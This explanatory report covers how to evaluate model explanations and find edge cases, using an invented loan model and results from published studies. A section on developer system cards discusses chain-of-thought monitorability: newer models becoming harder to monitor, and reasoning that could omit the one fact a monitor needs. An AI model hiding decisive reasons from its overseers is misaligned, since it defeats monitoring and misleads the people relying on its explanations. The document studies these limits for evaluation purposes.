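Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are imperfect but contain information about how models decide, so people should not discard them. Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model without further checks. These conclusions are compatible and the practical advice is similar, since Barez and colleagues would also keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring. They want researchers who present it as an explanation to report tests of its faithfulness.

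They disagree more about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they lead to the answer. Mayne and colleagues call it faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take a view close to Mayne's, treating faithful self-description as a form of consistency between what a model writes about itself and what it does. They propose training models for this consistency.

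An explanation can help people predict what a model will do and still give the wrong cause. In the town where missed payments and flagged postcodes always occur together, a model that ignores postcodes could blame every refusal on the postcode. Someone who believed this would predict every decision about a real applicant correctly. Since Mayne and colleagues mostly take their similar questions from real records, their test could not expose the error. The model that described carrying the one has the same problem, because anyone who adds numbers that way will predict its correct answers.

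This is harmless if an applicant only wants to know how the model would treat someone like her, but an auditor checking whether the model uses postcodes still has to edit the postcode directly. Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where a single failure is dangerous. They add that they tested models in situations with no clear incentive to mislead.

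### Scoring only the correct answers

Many researchers measure faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts individual reasoning steps, does this and calls it standard practice. The aim is to separate poor reasoning from failure at the task. But Pan and Pan (2026) show in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* that this restriction can bias the result.

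They gave models arithmetic problems with several linked steps. For each problem they also made a second version, in which they changed one intermediate value, and a program computed the new right answer. A model passed if it gave the new answer. Let A be 1 if the model passes and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if it solved the original problem and 0 otherwise. The difference between the pass rate on correctly solved problems and the pass rate on all problems is then

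gap = Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

The numerator is the covariance of A and C, which is positive if the model passes more often on problems it solved. The denominator is the share of problems it solved. The gap is zero if passing and solving are unrelated, or if the model solves every problem.

The largest run tested GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems, of which it solved 51.5 per cent. It passed on 50.7 per cent of all problems but on 58.1 per cent of those it had solved, a gap of 7.4 points. It therefore passed on only about 43 per cent of the problems it had not solved, which the usual practice would have left out. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and only the last of these was statistically significant.

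The gap arises partly because hard problems lower both rates, so keeping only the solved problems selects easier ones. Differences in the number of steps accounted for 42.8 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap, and the researchers could not attribute the rest. A model also fails the test if it makes a careless mistake on the changed problem, so the measure reflects arithmetic skill as well as faithfulness. This probably makes the gap larger than it would be if the test measured only faithfulness, but the formula holds for any pass/fail test.

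Pan and Pan recommend scoring every answer where possible and otherwise stating which answers the score covers. This matters a lot to the lender, because the applicants who most need a true explanation are those the model wrongly refused. The cue test also covers only some answers. Young's cues always pointed to wrong answers, so his rates describe only explanations of wrong answers that the model gave after a cue.

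### What developers report about their newest models

AI companies have already replaced many of the models in these studies, so the published rates may not apply to the model a team is using. Companies describe their pre-release tests in *system cards*, but these provide only some of the missing information. As Mayne and colleagues note, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

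The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists no separate section on reasoning faithfulness, although it lists sections on honesty and on analysing the model's internals. The card's summary mentions that the model often notes that it cannot introspect reliably, which is itself a self-report. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of an earlier model's card, objects that monitoring the written reasoning misses anything not written down.

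*Monitorability* is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as describing a "substantial decrease". In a later note on its alignment tests, the system card adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

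A model's reasoning can be monitorable without being fully faithful, and the reverse is also possible. Reasoning that leaves out some of the causes of an answer may still reveal misconduct, and a model can write a true account of most decisions but omit the one fact that a monitor needs. A lender therefore cannot infer from OpenAI's results whether GPT-6 Astra would give applicants the real reasons for a refusal. The lender would have to run the cue and editing tests on its own applications, with the version of the model it uses, and repeat them whenever the supplier changes that version.

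## Whether explanations help people predict and correct a model

An explanation can pass every faithfulness test and still be useless to its reader. The loan formula is perfectly faithful to the loan model, but many applicants could not use it to work out whether missed payments alone would lead to a refusal. An explanation is *useful* if it helps people do something better, such as predicting the model's output or noticing when the model is wrong. Usefulness depends on the reader and the task as well as the model, so measuring it usually requires testing explanations with people.

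### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers review applications, and the lender counts the model's errors that they catch |
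| Human-grounded | Laypeople | A simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's decisions about invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | None | A computed substitute | A program calculates infidelity or counts the features in each explanation |

Testing experts on the real task gives the strongest evidence, but their time is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the model's explanations with ones written by people, so the lender could check whether officers do as well with the model's explanations as with a colleague's. Laypeople are cheaper and easier to find, and they suit general questions, such as which format people understand best under time pressure.

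Removal metrics, such as deletion and infidelity, are computed substitutes for testing explanations on people. They are useful while a method is immature, but they are weak evidence of how well explanations help people unless earlier studies have linked them to human performance. For instance, a metric that rewards using fewer features would favour "flagged postcode" over "missed payments together with a flagged postcode", but the shorter explanation would lead a reader to expect the wrong decision for applicants with a flagged postcode and no missed payments.

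A simplified task also has to resemble the real one in the ways that matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several, including the user's time and expertise, and whether the user needs a general pattern or the reason for one decision. An officer with two minutes per application may need a different explanation of the same model than an auditor with two weeks.

### Running a simulation study

One of the simple tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim list is to ask people which of two explanations is better, but this mostly measures plausibility. A more informative task is *forward simulation*, in which participants predict the model's output for a given input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output, then reason about a changed input. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask participants to find a change that would produce a different output, as does *Rules or Weights?* (2026). Other researchers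 change the input themselves and ask participants to predict the new output, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test. Their forward simulation had four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the right answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
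3. They study the same examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The benefit of the explanations is the increase in participants' accuracy from the second step to the fourth. In the counterfactual version, participants predict the model's output for an altered copy of each input, first without an explanation of the model's original prediction and then with one.

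Participants may predict the correct answer instead of the model's output. In the population from the earlier permutation importance example, the loan model is right about seven of the eight kinds of applicant. Someone who knew who would repay, but nothing about the model, could predict 87.5 per cent of its decisions. The instructions should tell participants to predict the model's output even when they think it is wrong, and the test should include plenty of wrong outputs. If the model wrongly approved half the applicants in the test, predicting the correct answer would be only 50 per cent accurate.

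An explanation can also reveal the answer. Suppose participants have to predict the decision for the applicant who scores 90, and they see her Shapley values of 10, 40 and 30. They can add these to the reference score of 10, compare the total with the threshold of 60 and get the right answer without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test by showing explanations only for the study examples. In the forward task defined in *Rules or Weights?*, users can see an explanation of the input whose output they have to estimate, so a tester using that design has to check whether the explanation reveals the answer.

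Hase and Bansal's participants answered the same questions twice, so any improvement could come partly from practice. Researchers could measure the effect of practice with a control group that repeats the questions without explanations. They could instead randomly assign each person to see explanations or not, but this requires more participants because people differ in ability.

### What to measure

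Accuracy is the main measure in a simulation study, but the tester should also record participants' confidence and how long they take. Confidence should rise only where accuracy does, and an explanation that takes ten minutes to read may take up more of an officer's time than it saves. Guidance on *interpretability evaluation* from the University of York also lists users' trust and satisfaction as measures. These are weaker evidence, because a convincing false explanation could raise both.

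If people use the model's output as advice, the tester should count separately how often they accept right outputs and wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is called *over-reliance*, and overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose loan officers review 100 of the model's decisions, of which 80 are right, with these invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
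| Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 66 | 78 |

With explanations, the officers' accuracy rises by 12 points, but they catch only 6 of the model's errors instead of 10. They accept both right and wrong decisions 20 percentage points more often, so the explanations have made them more trusting but no better at telling good decisions from bad ones. If they had accepted all the model's decisions, they would have got 80 right, which is more than they did with the explanations.

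### Hong and Roth's study

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 student volunteers predict its answers. They took 50 yes/no general-knowledge questions and prepared seven changed versions of each. Language models wrote three, and the other four followed linguistic rules, such as replacing a word with a related one or reversing an assumption.

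In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question. They guessed GPT-4's answer to the changed question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason. They had to guess even if they had no idea. The second phase repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation added.

One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, and explained that Oscars have a different purpose, shape and weight. The changed question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. A participant who thought GPT-4's answer depended on shape and weight would predict yes, while one who thought it depended more on an Oscar's purpose would predict no.

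| Changed question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Word replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity word made stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| **Overall** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

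Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. In their abstract, Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent for people and language models, but for people it amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. They report no significance test for this gain, and practice could explain some of it because participants had already seen the questions. The written guidelines may also have confused participants by describing the explanation as GPT-4's reasoning about the changed question, when in the example shown it was about the original question.

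The participants' comments suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the changed question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous.

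### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, far more than the 2 points for people. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one set of questions, explanations raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent, mainly because it answered 91.4 per cent of the questions instead of 56.6 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent.

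The language models' predictions matched people's on 60.1 per cent of questions without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. On this evidence, a language model is a poor substitute for human participants. The human result corresponds to a normalised simulatability gain of about 5 per cent, less than half the lowest gain that Mayne and colleagues measured with language models as predictors, though the tasks were different.

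A program that stands in for human participants may still help a team choose which explanations to test on people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a program to do a participant's task with the help of an explanation, and compared its results with those of people. If a program trained for the task cannot use an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and the team can drop it before paying for a human study. People may still fail to use an explanation that the program used successfully.

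### When explanations persuade people to accept errors

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides direct evidence of over-reliance. The researchers showed each group of people a different kind of explanation for a language model's answers, when nobody could verify the answers. Written reasoning and explanations produced after the answer both made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call such explanations "persuasive but not informative".

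*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Warren and colleagues that had a different result. Participants checked factual claims with a model's help and could also see the evidence. Explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

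Access to evidence may explain the difference, although the studies also differed in other ways. The lender could easily act on this by showing officers the payment record next to the model's explanation. Officers could then see whether the explanation cited missed payments that never occurred. The record would not reveal a subtler fault, such as an explanation that omits the postcode.

The wording of an explanation may matter as well as its content. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment that separately varies the correctness of a model's reasoning and the confidence of its tone to see how each affects people's trust. The lender could do the same by planting false reasons in some test cases, with half of those reasons worded confidently and half hesitantly.

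### What the reviews find

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made decisions with or without explanations. The table gives the effect of explanations on accuracy as a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
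|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. If officers' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 raises it by less than one point, and the better studies suggest the effect is smaller. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for explanations of what would have to change for the output to differ.

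Haag thinks it matters more whether the explanation suits the task. This is plausible, but the analysis did not test it. Haag also excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output, so the results only cover whether explanations improve people's decisions. An explanation that does little to improve decisions might still help an auditor understand the model.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that most experiments give people no chance to learn when to trust the model. They reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had compared people working with AI to the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 10 of the studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

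When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimated effect was 0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other feature of the studies that provided it may explain the difference.

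The negative figure does not mean that explanations made people's decisions worse. The loan officers in the invented example made 66 correct decisions without explanations and 78 with them, but they would also count as a failure by this standard because the model alone would have made 80.

Feedback is hard to provide in lending because a loan can take years to go bad, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Officers could practise on old loans whose outcomes the lender knows, including some that the model gets wrong, and see the outcome after each decision. The lender could withhold the outcomes from a randomly chosen group of officers, which would provide the comparison missing from all 74 studies.

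## Finding and testing edge cases

An accuracy test consists mostly of ordinary inputs, so a model can pass it and still fail on applications that are rare, extreme or close to a limit. A team can look for such edge cases in four places:

- **The specification** lists the limits of each field, the fields that people may leave blank, and fields that can contradict each other.
- **The data** contain small *slices*, subsets with a shared property, whose errors barely affect the overall average.
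- **The model** has a decision boundary, and small changes to inputs near it can reverse the decision.
- **Past incidents** include complaints, overturned decisions and accidents.

### Stating the correct behaviour first

For each case, the team should write down the correct behaviour before running the model, because almost any output can seem reasonable afterwards. Sometimes the correct behaviour is to refuse to answer or to ask a person. In this test plan for the loan model, the correct behaviour comes from an imagined lending policy.

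| Source | Test input | Correct behaviour | What the loan model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Low income, flagged postcode, payment record blank | Ask for the record | Scores 40 and approves |
| Specification | "No missed payments", but a date for the last missed payment | Send to a loan officer | Ignores the date and approves |
| Data | An applicant who has never borrowed, so has no payments to miss | Send to a loan officer | Approves, as if she had always paid on time |
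| Model | An applicant who scores exactly 60 | Decline | Declines |
| Past incident | Flagged postcode, and payments that failed only because of a bank's computer fault | Disregard those payments | Scores at least 80 and declines |

An incident is more useful as the basis for several tests than for just one. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) mentions a Tesla on autopilot that hit a trailer because the system did not recognise the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Repeating this exact scene would only show whether the developers had fixed this one case. They could also vary the trailer's colour and height and the brightness of the sky.

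### Missing values and limits

The first row of the table is the most dangerous because nothing appears to go wrong. The applicant has missed payments, so her score should be 90, but the software stores her blank payment record as 0. The model then scores her at 40 and approves the loan. For both kinds of applicant that the model declines, a blank payment or postcode field turns the refusal into an approval. A blank income field never changes a decision. The errors all favour the applicant, so applicants won't complain, and some may learn to leave a field blank.

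A blank field can mean that the applicant has never borrowed, that she withheld the information, or that the lender's software failed to fetch it. In the pneumonia data described earlier, staff had apparently entered 0 when a patient's heart rate was normal. The team should test each meaning separately, and the software should store missing values in a way that can't be confused with real ones.

For a numerical field, the most informative tests are at the limit and just either side of it. Let M again be the share of recent payments an applicant missed. With adequate income and a flagged postcode, the score is 30 + 50M, which reaches 60 at M = 0.6.

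| M | Score | Correct behaviour | Fault that this test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 59.5 | Approve | The software rounds the score to 60 before comparing it |
| 0.60 | 60 | Decline | The software declines only scores above 60 |
| 0.61 | 60.5 | Decline | Someone set the threshold at 61 instead of 60 |
| 60 | 3,030 | Reject the entry as invalid | Someone entered a percentage, and the software accepted it |

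Tests at M = 0.5 and M = 0.7 would miss all of these faults.

### Covering pairs of values

Some faults appear only when two values occur together. Suppose the lender's next model has five features, A to E, and the team picks four values for each, such as low, typical, extreme and missing. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, which may be too many if a person has to state the correct behaviour for each. *Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values from two different features occurs in at least one test.

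Any two features have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and a single test contains only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. For five features, 16 tests are also enough. Each cell below is one test and gives the values of C, D and E, numbered 1 to 4.

| | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A = 1** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
| **A = 2** | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4 |
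| **A = 3** | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |
| **A = 4** | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

For example, C = 2 and E = 4 occur together only in the test with A = 1 and B = 2. Mathematicians call such a table an *orthogonal array*. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) describes these and the more general *covering arrays*, in which a combination may occur more than once. NIST publishes ready-made covering arrays.

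The 16 tests include only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values, so they would probably miss a fault that needs three particular values. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, therefore recommends going beyond pairs to catch elusive failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, single values caused roughly 40 per cent of failures, pairs caused another 30 per cent, and combinations of up to three values accounted for almost 90 per cent in total.

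These figures are for ordinary software, in which a programmer's rule usually uses only a few variables. A trained model can combine all its features in every output, so pairwise tests may find a smaller share of its faults. Pairwise tests are most clearly useful for the code around the model, such as the code that reads forms and fills in missing values.

### CheckList

Text has no fixed list of fields and values to combine. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a method called CheckList, which organises tests of language systems in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events, fairness and resistance to typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

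- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple examples with known answers.
- An *invariance test* changes something that should not affect the output, such as the name of a city in a complaint about an airline.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make a message seem more positive.

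The last two types don't need labelled data because they compare two outputs of the same system. The team considers each cell of the grid and writes tests wherever the combination makes sense.

A template generates many test sentences from one pattern. For example, "I NEGATION POSITIVE-VERB the THING" produces "I didn't love the food" and every other combination of the listed words, so 5 negations, 8 verbs and 10 things make 400 sentences. CheckList's software can also use a language model to suggest words for a gap, and the tester sorts the suggestions. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions included "enjoyed", "liked" and "regret".

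In November 2019, the researchers tested systems sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows some of their failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
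| Changed opinion ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it") | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| Different place name, same opinion | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Negative phrase added, but the score becomes more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

These products have presumably changed a lot since then, so the rates are mainly evidence that the method finds faults that ordinary tests miss. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, correctly classified 91.5 and 93.9 per cent of benchmark reviews that contained a negation, but failed 74.0 and 30.2 per cent of tests such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". A real review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can often classify it correctly without understanding the negation.

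Swapping two words in a template can also reveal a bias. The researchers gave a question-answering model statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1 per cent of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2 per cent of the time when the doctor was a man. For secretaries the bias was reversed, with the model wrongly choosing the man in 4.0 per cent of cases and the woman in 60.5 per cent.

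Ribeiro and colleagues then spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial systems. The team was already adding examples to its benchmarks after fixing bugs, including bugs that customers had found. In the session, it came up with about 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and discovered many new bugs. The earlier examples had not been enough because tests based on past incidents cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

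The researchers also gave 18 people with experience of language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. They divided the participants into three equal groups. These are the averages per person:

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
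| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounts for most of the improvement. Templates greatly increased the number of examples but added less than one bug per person, which is a small difference for groups of six people. A team with little time should probably start with a good list of capabilities. For a language model that reads loan applications, the list might include negation ("has never missed a payment"), dates, currencies and joint applicants.

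### Slice discovery

CheckList depends on people thinking of the right capability to test. *Slice discovery* instead searches the model's errors for groups with something in common. With tabular data, a program can compute the error rate for every value of every feature and for pairs of values, but photographs and X-rays rarely have labels for the relevant property. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs partly by the chest drain used to treat them. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, but the records may not show who has one.

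Their method, Domino, has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate network, trained on pictures paired with text, converts each input into a list of numbers. Similar pictures get similar numbers, and so do phrases that describe them.
2. **Slice.** A statistical procedure groups inputs that have similar numbers, the same right answer and the same model output. A group might contain X-rays of collapsed lungs that the model labelled healthy.
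3. **Describe.** The program averages the numbers in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and finds the phrase that matches the result best.

The second step chooses the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here i runs over inputs and j over groups, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are input i's embedding, right answer and model output. If γ is 0, the program groups inputs only by what they look like. If γ is large, it groups them mainly by type of error, and the inputs in a group may then share no theme that a person can recognise.

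To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak slice. Domino found 36 per cent of the slices, compared with at most 23 per cent for earlier methods. The researchers warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security, which seems right given that Domino missed almost two thirds of the known slices.

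A discovered slice is only a hypothesis, partly because a search through many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. If a model's error rate is 10 per cent everywhere and a program examines 1,000 slices of 20 cases each, about 43 of them will have an error rate of at least 25 per cent by chance. The team should therefore find slices in one part of the data and measure their error rates in another, with enough cases in each slice.

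The description of a slice needs a separate check. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested slice discovery with users and found that they formed different hypotheses from the same slice. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all the images that fitted it.

For example, the lender might find a slice with many wrong approvals and describe it as "seasonal workers". It should then collect new records of seasonal workers and compare the model's error rate on them with its rate on similar applicants in permanent jobs. If the two rates are about equal, the description is wrong, even if every applicant in the original slice was a seasonal worker. The errors might instead come from a form that only one branch uses.

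### Searching with the model's score

A tester can use the model's score to find inputs near the decision boundary. The simplest search starts from an ordinary input, tries several small changes, keeps the one that brings the score closest to the threshold, and repeats.

Suppose an applicant has adequate income, a flagged postcode and M = 0.2, which gives a score of 40. Raising M by 0.1 would bring the score to 45, while changing her income to low would bring it to 50, so the search keeps the income change. Raising M to 0.3 and then to 0.4 takes the score to 55 and then 60. The search has now found two applicants with low incomes and flagged postcodes on opposite sides of the threshold.

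The limit was M = 0.6 with an adequate income, so low income now changes some decisions, whereas it changed none when M was yes or no. The search cannot show whether this is a fault. The lender has to decide whether its policy allows a lower limit for people on low incomes.

A tester who can see only decisions can also find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between an approved and a declined input. Seven runs narrow the range for M from 1 to less than 0.01.

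A program with access to the inside of a neural network can use gradients to change thousands of pixels at once. Pei and colleagues' program, DeepXplore, used this method to alter an image until several networks trained for the same task disagreed, which suggests that at least one of them was wrong. In one case, a driving model correctly steered left in the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker copy.

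Using other models as the test oracle saves labelling, but it misses mistakes that all the models make. A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong, so a person still has to check.

### Using attributions to choose what to change

Attributions can speed up a search by suggesting which features to change. For the loan applicant who scores 90, missed payments and the postcode have the highest Shapley values, so a team with time for only a few tests might first try extreme and missing values of those two features.

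*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) automated this idea. The program represents each handwritten digit as curves that pass through or near a set of control points. It computes a heatmap, picks a control point near a highlighted area, moves the point slightly and runs the model again. The researchers compared it with an existing program that moves random points in random directions.

| Method | Starting digits misclassified after 500 rounds |
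|---|---|
| Random point, random direction | 43% |
| Point chosen from the heatmap, random direction | 54% |
| Point chosen from the heatmap, moved towards a highlighted area | 97% |

These figures are for Grad-CAM++, a version of the Grad-CAM method described earlier. Most of the gain came from the direction of the change rather than the choice of point. For a simulated car, the method led to at most 27 per cent more failures than random changes, and using the heatmap to choose the direction did not help much.

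Some of the recorded failures were not model errors. When Chen and colleagues showed people the misclassified images, they recognised about 90 per cent as digits, but only about 70 per cent still looked like the original digit. If the search alters a 3 until it looks like an 8, then 8 is the correct label. A raw count of failures therefore overstates the number of faults, and someone has to check that the correct label has stayed the same.

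The team should also reserve some tests for features with low attributions. A search guided by global scores would probably miss the rare code described earlier, which determines the output in a few cases but has little effect on average.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

After all these searches, a team still needs to know whether it has tested enough. Software engineers often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. This doesn't work for neural networks, because nearly all their code runs for every input. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input usually reached 100 per cent code coverage. They proposed *neuron coverage* instead:

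neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. A neuron that no test activates may be part of a rule that the tests missed. DeepXplore searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made models disagree, and found thousands of errors in 15 models.

Critics question whether coverage contributed much to this success. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors were more likely found by deliberately searching for inputs that fool the model. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises further evidence against the measure. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a test set's coverage was not correlated with the number of misclassified natural inputs it contained. Dong and colleagues studied 100 networks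 and found that neither high coverage nor robustness implied the other.

Later measures use more information than an on/off count. One, *neural coverage* (NLC), measures how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

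The paper that introduced NLC suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value. But the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs 5 and −5 come first, the final value is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the measure by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

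Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMa in *Antidote or Placebo?*. If coverage detects faults, inputs that cause errors should increase it more than harmless noisy inputs do, but the difference was only 0.32 per cent. Coverage was a better indicator of variety, following the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30.

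Neuron coverage can therefore help a team notice that its tests are all alike, but the evidence does not support using it as a target. Activating a neuron once reveals little, because the same neuron takes part in many computations. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the parts of the network that matter most to its behaviour, which is more reasonable but still measures activity inside the model. For most teams, a list of the capabilities, slices and value pairs they have tested is easier to interpret.

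### Edge cases written by language models

Language models can write edge cases quickly, but most studies of how well they do it look at tests of ordinary programs. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 look for bugs in 100 Python packages. The agent read the documentation, wrote down properties that the code should always have, and tested them on many generated inputs. For example, it found that a NumPy function sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that should never produce them.

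The agent wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56. The researchers discarded the fifth that the model had scored lowest and reviewed 50 of the rest, chosen at random. They judged 56 per cent to be real bugs and 32 per cent to be worth reporting to the developers. Of the 21 reports with the model's highest score, 18 described real bugs. A common mistake was misunderstanding the programmer's intention. For example, the agent reported that a function for finding the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the developers had intended that result for a different calendar.

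Results from other studies vary widely, partly because the tasks differ.

- Tanaka (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, used 16 programming problems whose standard solutions contained bugs. General properties found 11 of the bugs, specific examples also found 11, and the two together found 13.
- *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), which includes 29 real bugs, reports that model-written tests detected faults at four times the rate of people's general-purpose tests. The two sets had almost the same code coverage.
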